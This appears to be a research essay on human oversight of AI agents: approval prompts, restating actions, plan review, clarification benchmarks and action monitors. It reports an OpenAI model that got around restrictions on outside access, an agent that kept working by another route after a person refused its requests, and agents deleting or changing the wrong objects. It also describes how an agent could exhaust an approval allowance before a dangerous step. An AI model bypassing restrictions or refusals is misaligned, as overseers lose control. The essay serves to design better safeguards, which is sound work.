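Agent designers broadly agree on which actions need a person's approval. Under the sample instructions in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an agent must ask before actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others, such as dropping database tables or sending messages. *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses a similar rule for actions that are irreversible, harmful or impactful, and also requires approval whenever the system is unsure. That last requirement is sensible when a person approves with a click, but if they had to restate each action, it could easily produce far more than ten restatements a day.

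Agreement on particular actions may be weaker. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers, who each judged 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and another only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the score is weak evidence about human colleagues. Turan also filled the set with hard cases, which would lower agreement.

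People agree much more on what a tool does. In Yan's study, three human annotators labelled 120 tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the tool affects anyone beyond the user. Their agreement scores were 0.88 and 0.89. Factual questions like these are probably a better way to choose the ten than asking how risky an action feels.

Facts about a tool aren't enough, though, because the same tool might delete a temporary file or the shop's database. Relying on labels can also lead to prompts about many tools that aren't destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated that if applications asked about every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share of cases in which users have to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent for tools that looked destructive but weren't.

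Making actions reversible reduces the number that need approval in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. A user can review 150 edits together at the end of the task and discard them if they are wrong. The system can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, so actions that could cause either still need approval first.

For the remaining actions, software could ask three factual questions:

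- Does the action affect money, or people other than the user?
- Would restoring the previous state take more than an hour or lose data?
- Did the agent choose the target itself?

The system could require a restatement when at least two of the answers are yes. Deleting orders-b would qualify even if the system didn't know about the shop, because the agent chose the database and restoring last night's backup would lose a day's data, but deleting a folder of temporary files would not. The thresholds are guesses, and a team should test them on a few weeks of logged actions to see how many prompts they produce and which past incidents they would have missed.

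Ten should be a target for the rule, not a limit that the software enforces. If the software stopped asking after ten, a faulty or manipulated agent could use up the allowance with harmless requests before attempting a dangerous one. Asking about everything has a similar weakness. In a simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones and assumed that the reviewer tires after 25 reviews. A policy that sent 88 percent of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time, while a policy that sent 26 percent still caught it. These results depend on assumed fatigue rather than observations of people, but the mechanism is plausible.

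### A trial with planted wrong actions

A trial of restatement should use people who already work with agents every day, and the same ten or so selected prompts a day for everyone. All participants would see the same accurate description of the action and the same facts about its target, such as the number of active connections to a database. Without that, a better result could come from better information. The software would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

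| Group | What the person does before approving | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Reads the prompt and clicks | Baseline |
| Delay | Waits as long as restating usually takes, then clicks | Separates time from restating |
| Retype | Types the displayed name of the target | Tests attention without a real comparison |
| State first | Names the target and effect, then sees the prompt | Tests comparison with the person's intention |

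In the fourth group, the software would also need to record whether the person's first answer matched the command. A mismatch is evidence for the comparison effect. If the answer matched but the person refused the action after reading the facts, the restatement alone didn't expose the error.

Researchers could add a group that writes the action's expected consequences. The program that judges the answers could make errors, so researchers should first test it on stored answers that people have already graded.

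The trial would run for 12 weeks, or about 60 working days, so each person would see about 600 selected prompts. Researchers would replace 20 of those, or 1 in 30, with wrong actions. In half of the replacements, the agent would propose the wrong target, as with orders-prod. In the other half, the target would match the person's request, but the facts on the screen would show that deleting or changing it was a bad idea. Two or three people who know the work should agree beforehand that each planted action is wrong, and the researchers should drop any that these reviewers dispute.

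The software must never carry out a planted action, even if the person approves it. It must also tell anyone who approves one that the action wasn't carried out, because they might otherwise continue working as if it had been. Participants would therefore know that the trial contains tests, and would probably be more careful than usual. That should affect all four groups, so comparing them would still be useful even if the error rates were lower than in ordinary use.

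The errors should be rarer than in the existing studies. Half of the actions in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 in Yan's study were overreaches, so participants had good reason to keep looking for errors. Even a rate of 1 in 30 is probably far higher than an ordinary user encounters.

The main measure would be the share of planted actions that people approve, reported separately for wrong targets and bad consequences. Researchers would also need to count:

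- legitimate actions that people refuse
- the time people spend on each prompt
- pasted answers, and answers identical to the previous one
- people who switch to automatic approval.

Anyone who turns the prompts off should stay in the analysis, and planted actions they receive afterwards should count as approved. Otherwise, a design could look effective because the analysis left out people who found it tiresome and turned it off.

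A few surprise questions after approval ("What did you just allow?") could show whether people had taken in the action. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) similarly measured how well people understood an agent's completed task, and included tasks where the agent had made an error. In one, the agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old ones before updating the spreadsheet. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so people have to understand the process to catch the error.

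Each group of 60 people would see 1,200 planted actions in total. If people who clicked let through 40 percent and people who restated let through 30 percent, the trial would detect the difference about 85 percent of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person. It would be less likely to detect a gradual decline, but comparing the first four weeks with the last four would at least reveal a large one. Earlier tests of typing and re-entry lasted months at most, so a smaller group should continue for another six months.

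### Annoyance and blame

Annoyance matters because an annoyed user can often turn off the approval step for an agent's actions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which stricter requirements improved people's decisions but made the system less pleasant to use.

Suppose that people let through 55 percent of unsafe actions when they approve by clicking and 25 percent when they must restate the action first. If 40 percent of users respond to the restatement requirement by turning it off and approving everything automatically, the overall share of unsafe actions let through is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100, or 55 percent, the same as with clicking. This is the strongest reason to reserve restatement for a few actions. An employer could also prevent people from turning the requirement off, but they might then paste in their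 answers.

Restating also leaves a record that an employer could use against the approver. If the developer typed "delete orders-b" and the shop went down, her manager could say she knew exactly what she was approving. She didn't know the shop had moved, and typing the name gave her no way to find out. A record would be fairer to her if she had written the consequence, such as "removes an unused copy", because it would show what she believed and point to the information she lacked.

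The company would still be responsible for letting the agent reach the database. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during development work. Removing that access would have protected the database even if someone answered a prompt carelessly. If a company adds restatement but leaves the access in place, it mostly moves the responsibility to its staff.

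### False descriptions and bad plans

A person who restates a false description may become more confident in it. If the prompt says "delete the test database" while the command deletes orders-prod, she can repeat the description correctly and still approve the wrong action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that the person can see what the agent is about to do only through the dialog. Software should therefore build the prompt from the actual command, not from the agent's summary. It should also ask again if the details change after approval, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

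Even the actual command may not reveal its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do, so a person could restate it accurately without knowing what she was approving. The software could instead run the command on a temporary copy of the files and list the ones that changed, or warn her that the effects are unknown.

Bad plans are harder to deal with, because a person can restate one accurately and still approve it. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. Some probably thought the call was a good idea, so not every approval was a mistake. But 12 allowed it to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 allowed it to read private messages.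 Saying "delete the old timesheet" would not have told them that the deletion was not part of the task.

In these cases, it is better to ask the person which part of her request the action serves. If she has to write "I asked for this because...", she may find she can't finish the sentence. But she may also invent a reason, since calling an airport before a flight is easy to justify. No study shows which would happen more often.

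Plans that spread the harm over several steps are an even bigger problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, with either of the two most informative prompts. Restating the last step won't reveal the earlier steps that make it a violation.

Refusing one step may not stop the plan either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still obeying the refusals. A developer who stops the deletion of orders-b should therefore be able to block every other way of removing its data, including emptying its tables one by one.

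## AI agents restating their instructions before acting

An approval prompt appears only after the agent has interpreted its instructions. If the agent misunderstood them, the user may spend an hour approving steps towards something she never asked for. The agent could instead read its instructions back before it starts, as a pilot reads back a clearance. The user would then have to check the read-back for errors, as an air traffic controller does.

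### Cleaning up the old customer files

Suppose the manager of a small firm tells an agent to "clean up the old customer files". She wants it to archive the files of customers who have closed their accounts, but the agent thinks she wants it to delete every customer file that hasn't changed for two years. That would include contracts with current customers, which rarely change after signing.

| The agent's reply | What the manager can learn from it |
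|---|---|
| No reply; it starts deleting | Nothing, until someone misses a file |
| "I'll clean up the old customer files." | The agent received her words |
| "I'll delete every customer file that hasn't changed since October 2024." | It will delete files instead of archiving them, and it judges their age by the last change |
| "I'll delete these 212 files", with a list of names and customers | It will delete files, and whose files they are |

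A user learns almost nothing when an agent repeats her instructions word for word. A pilot who repeats a heading may reveal that he misheard a number, but an agent receives typed text exactly as the user wrote it. Any error is in how the agent interprets the text, which repeating the words doesn't show.

The paraphrase reveals the misunderstanding fastest because it replaces "clean up" and "old" with words that have one plausible meaning here. "I'll tidy the outdated customer records" is also a paraphrase, but it is as ambiguous as the instruction. A patient who puts an instruction into his own words has usually had to understand it, but a language model can find synonyms for almost any sentence, so new wording alone is weak evidence that it has interpreted the instruction correctly.

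The plan takes longer to read but can expose errors that a good paraphrase would not. Suppose the agent had correctly proposed to archive the files of customers with closed accounts. The manager would agree, forgetting that one customer had closed an account last year and opened another. She could catch the mistake only if the plan listed the files and she read as far as that customer's.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

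Designers of telephone enquiry systems faced a similar choice decades ago, because speech recognition often got callers' words wrong. A system that recognised "Boston" could ask "You want Boston?", which is an explicit confirmation, or "What time to Boston?", an implicit confirmation that moves on to the next question while giving the caller a chance to object. The dissertation *Error awareness and recovery in conversational spoken language interfaces* gives a similar pair from a room-booking system: "Did you say you wanted a room starting at 10 a.m.?" and "starting at 10 a.m. … until what time?"

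Implicit confirmation saves time but makes errors awkward to correct. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 120 dialogues in which 20 people asked two Dutch systems for train times. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller ignored the question and repeated the request. People used an average of 7.1 words to answer an implicit confirmation that contained an error, compared with 3.4 for an explicit one.

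Explicit confirmation didn't always get a clear answer either. Callers used "no" or an equivalent in only 57 percent of their replies to wrong explicit confirmations. Some gave the right information instead, so a system that detected only "no" would have missed their objections. Krahmer and colleagues excluded cases in which callers accepted a wrong result, so the analysis doesn't show how often callers overlooked an error.

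An agent could confirm a deletion implicitly by asking, "Shall I keep a list of the files I delete?" A manager who answers "yes, please" has apparently agreed to a deletion she may not have noticed. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of speech systems, recommends implicit confirmation only when the system is confident and an error would do little harm. It recommends explicit confirmation before anything the system can't undo.

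Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when the conversation runs into trouble. That suits a timetable enquiry, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but not a deletion, where the user may not notice a mistake until a contract is missing.

### How often agents ask

Agents often act on unclear instructions without checking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. They gave the agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository, and worded each task in 32 ways. Some wordings named the exact target, while others used phrases like "the old one". The researchers turned off approval prompts, so the agent's own caution was the only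 safeguard against acting on an unclear instruction.

Depending on the combination, the agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs. These figures include runs with clear instructions, where they had no need to ask. When they did act, vague targets caused the most trouble:

| Runs in which the agent acted | Exact target named | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
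| Changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |

The agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). They asked questions more often when the target was vague, but not consistently when the purpose was vague or the stakes were higher. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger does not. If so, designers can't expect agents to restate the most dangerous steps most carefully on their own.

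How often an agent asks the user depends on its harness as well as its model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking the user a more obvious option.

Most of their combinations used small models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks whose instructions were partly ambiguous or missing. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of these runs in three harnesses and 26.6 percent in a fourth.

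Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data. This doesn't show whether it asks often enough, because people interrupt only when they notice something wrong.

### How much the answers help

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the user in 516 tasks involving shopping, email and other everyday applications. In one example, the user asks to return "the shirt I bought last week", but the order history contains several. The user knows which one to return but says so only if the agent asks.

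GPT-5.5 completed 78.1 percent of the tasks when it had all the facts from the start, 41.8 percent when it had to ask the user for the missing ones, and 12.8 percent when the user refused to supply them. Asking therefore recovered about 29 of the 65 percentage points lost when the facts were unavailable. The true recovery is probably somewhat higher, because the 41.8 percent excludes tasks that the agent completed without asking every expected question.

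The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6 percent. When agents failed, they had asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions. Other agents got a useful answer but then violated a requirement from the original instructions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have performed with answers. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions.

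| What was wrong with the instructions | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates generously assume that each answer would supply all the missing information. Even so, success stays far below 76.5 percent, largely because the agents rarely asked questions.

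Missing restrictions are the hardest gaps for an agent to fix by asking. In those runs, agents completed 77.5 percent of the tasks but complied with the unstated restrictions only 4.7 percent of the time. People often leave out such rules. The manager might not mention that her firm must keep invoices for seven years, and the agent may have no reason to ask. Seeing "invoices, 2022" listed for deletion in the agent's plan could remind her. A plan can therefore help even with gaps that the agent doesn't recognise.

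Asking more questions doesn't always improve results. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, while users had more to answer. In *LHAW* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of theirs.

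Telling a model to ask when something is unclear may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training may work better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the unclear instructions in a benchmark. Its decision whether to ask was correct for 84 percent of all instructions, clear and unclear.

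### How people review an agent's plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the user reviews a plan before the agent starts work. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and had 24 people do one task with it and another without. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a large table. In plan mode, the agent first asked questions, then proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. If someone left a necessary question unanswered, the plan stated what the agent had assumed.

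The 24 participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only 10 people changed the first plan, and only 2 edited its text directly. On average, participants gave 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and 0.7 after seeing a plan.

The plans may have needed few changes because the questions had already settled the important points. Or people may have made few changes because they could accept a plan with one click, whereas a question required them to supply some content. The study can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, an agent that is unsure what "old" means should ask the manager instead of putting its guess in step 3.

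People using plan mode made fewer rounds of corrections afterwards (1.4 compared with 2.2), but they took longer per task (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8) and produced similar spreadsheets. Fourteen of them spoke favourably about being able to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it.

When people change an agent's plan, they often make it more precise. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), where one agent planned and others carried out the steps, users most often edited messages to add more specific instructions. Without these, the other agents had to interpret vague steps themselves. A plan to "remove outdated records" is similarly vague, because the manager can approve it without deciding which records the agent will delete.

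A reader can also miss an error in a sentence that looks clear. Suppose the agent says it will "archive inactive customer files". The manager wants to archive the files of inactive customers and reads the sentence that way, but the agent archives any inactive customer file, even if the customer is active. The sentence is fluent and uses the right words, so she has little reason to question it. Expectation bias affects her as it affects controllers, and someone tired of approval prompts may not read the sentence at all.

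Kumar and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for everyday tasks, as evidence that plausible but incorrect plans can mislead users about how far to trust an agent. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often people accept a wrong paraphrase of their own instructions. Researchers could test this by planting errors, for example by changing "archive" to "delete" in an otherwise correct paraphrase.

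### Correct restatements followed by wrong actions

Even if the manager catches every wrong paraphrase, the agent may later do something else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. During an evaluation, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public project it was working on had its own instructions to post results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions and got around restrictions meant to block outside access.

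OpenAI doesn't report whether the model restated its instructions. If it had said "I'll post the results only to Slack", a person checking the restatement would have had no reason to object, because it was correct. A better restatement might have exposed the conflict: "The project asks for results on GitHub, but I'll post only to Slack." That would have warned the person about a likely failure but not prevented it.

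An agent can also lose track of an instruction. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and reports that training them on this problem helped them stay within their instructions for longer. So a restatement at the start is weaker evidence of how the agent will act in the tenth hour than in the first minute. A pilot who reads back a frequency and then dials another makes a similar error, but usually within seconds.

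The plan on the screen may differ from the one the agent works from. In *Magentic-UI*, the plan that users can edit differs from the agent's internal version, and the software has to translate their changes. An agent may also start acting when it is only supposed to be planning. When Kumar's team first gave one agent instructions for both planning and acting, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning.

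### Restating less, and restating again

A manager is more likely to read three sentences than a list of 212 files. The agent could say, "I'm taking 'old' to mean unchanged for two years. I'll delete 212 files, of which 38 belong to current customers. There is no backup." She could still open the full list, but the summary contains the assumption, the irreversible step and the fact most likely to change her mind.

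This relies on the agent to identify its own assumptions. If it takes "old" to mean "unchanged" without considering other meanings, it won't mention them. Software can supply some of the missing information by using the proposed commands to work out the number of files, their owners and the state of the backup. Ji and colleagues recommend that harnesses require a set form of confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, which makes sense given how little the stakes affected the agents they tested.

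When the plan changes, the agent should restate it, because approval of the old plan doesn't cover the new one, just as the driver's call at Hizen-Ryuo didn't cover the changed signal. Suppose the customer-files agent finds that some files are locked and decides to delete the whole folder. It should show the manager the difference: "Instead of 212 files, I'll now delete the whole folder, which contains 1,900." If it shows her the complete plan again, she may assume it is the one she has already read.

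*Plover* (2026) reports a study in which six people tried an early tool for directing agents that operate a computer's screen. There was some confusion over whether a proposed plan replaced the current one or added to it, and the researchers concluded that users needed short summaries of what had changed.

After the user gives an important answer, the agent could also restate the earlier requirements that still apply. This might expose the kind of forgetting that occurred in *AppWorld-UL*. To avoid constant interruptions, it could restate only when the target, the type of action or the recipient changes, and not when harmless steps are reordered.

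### Checking actions against the agreed plan

An agent that has forgotten its plan won't report departing from it, so a separate program should check the agent's actions against the plan. Suppose the manager corrects the agent and agrees to a list of 174 files to archive. The program stores the list and the one permitted operation, moving files to the archive. If the agent tries to delete a file or move one that isn't on the list, the program blocks the action and asks her. This resembles Gander's automatic check of the routes crews have entered.

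The program has to be outside the agent's control. Kumar and colleagues solved their problem by assigning planning to a separate agent with no tools for editing the spreadsheet. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system intercept destructive commands, regardless of why the agent issued them. The GitHub case shows that a restriction can still fail if a persistent agent finds a way around it.

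A program can easily compare file names, but many plans are less exact. If the agreed step is "make the welcome page friendlier", a program can check that the agent edits only that page, but not whether each change makes the page friendlier. A series of permitted steps can also add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

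OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI was assessing its own system and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

An automatic comparison can't detect a wrong plan, just as it can't detect a mistaken clearance. If the manager skims the first proposal and agrees to delete the 212 files, every deletion will match what she approved, and the program will allow them all.
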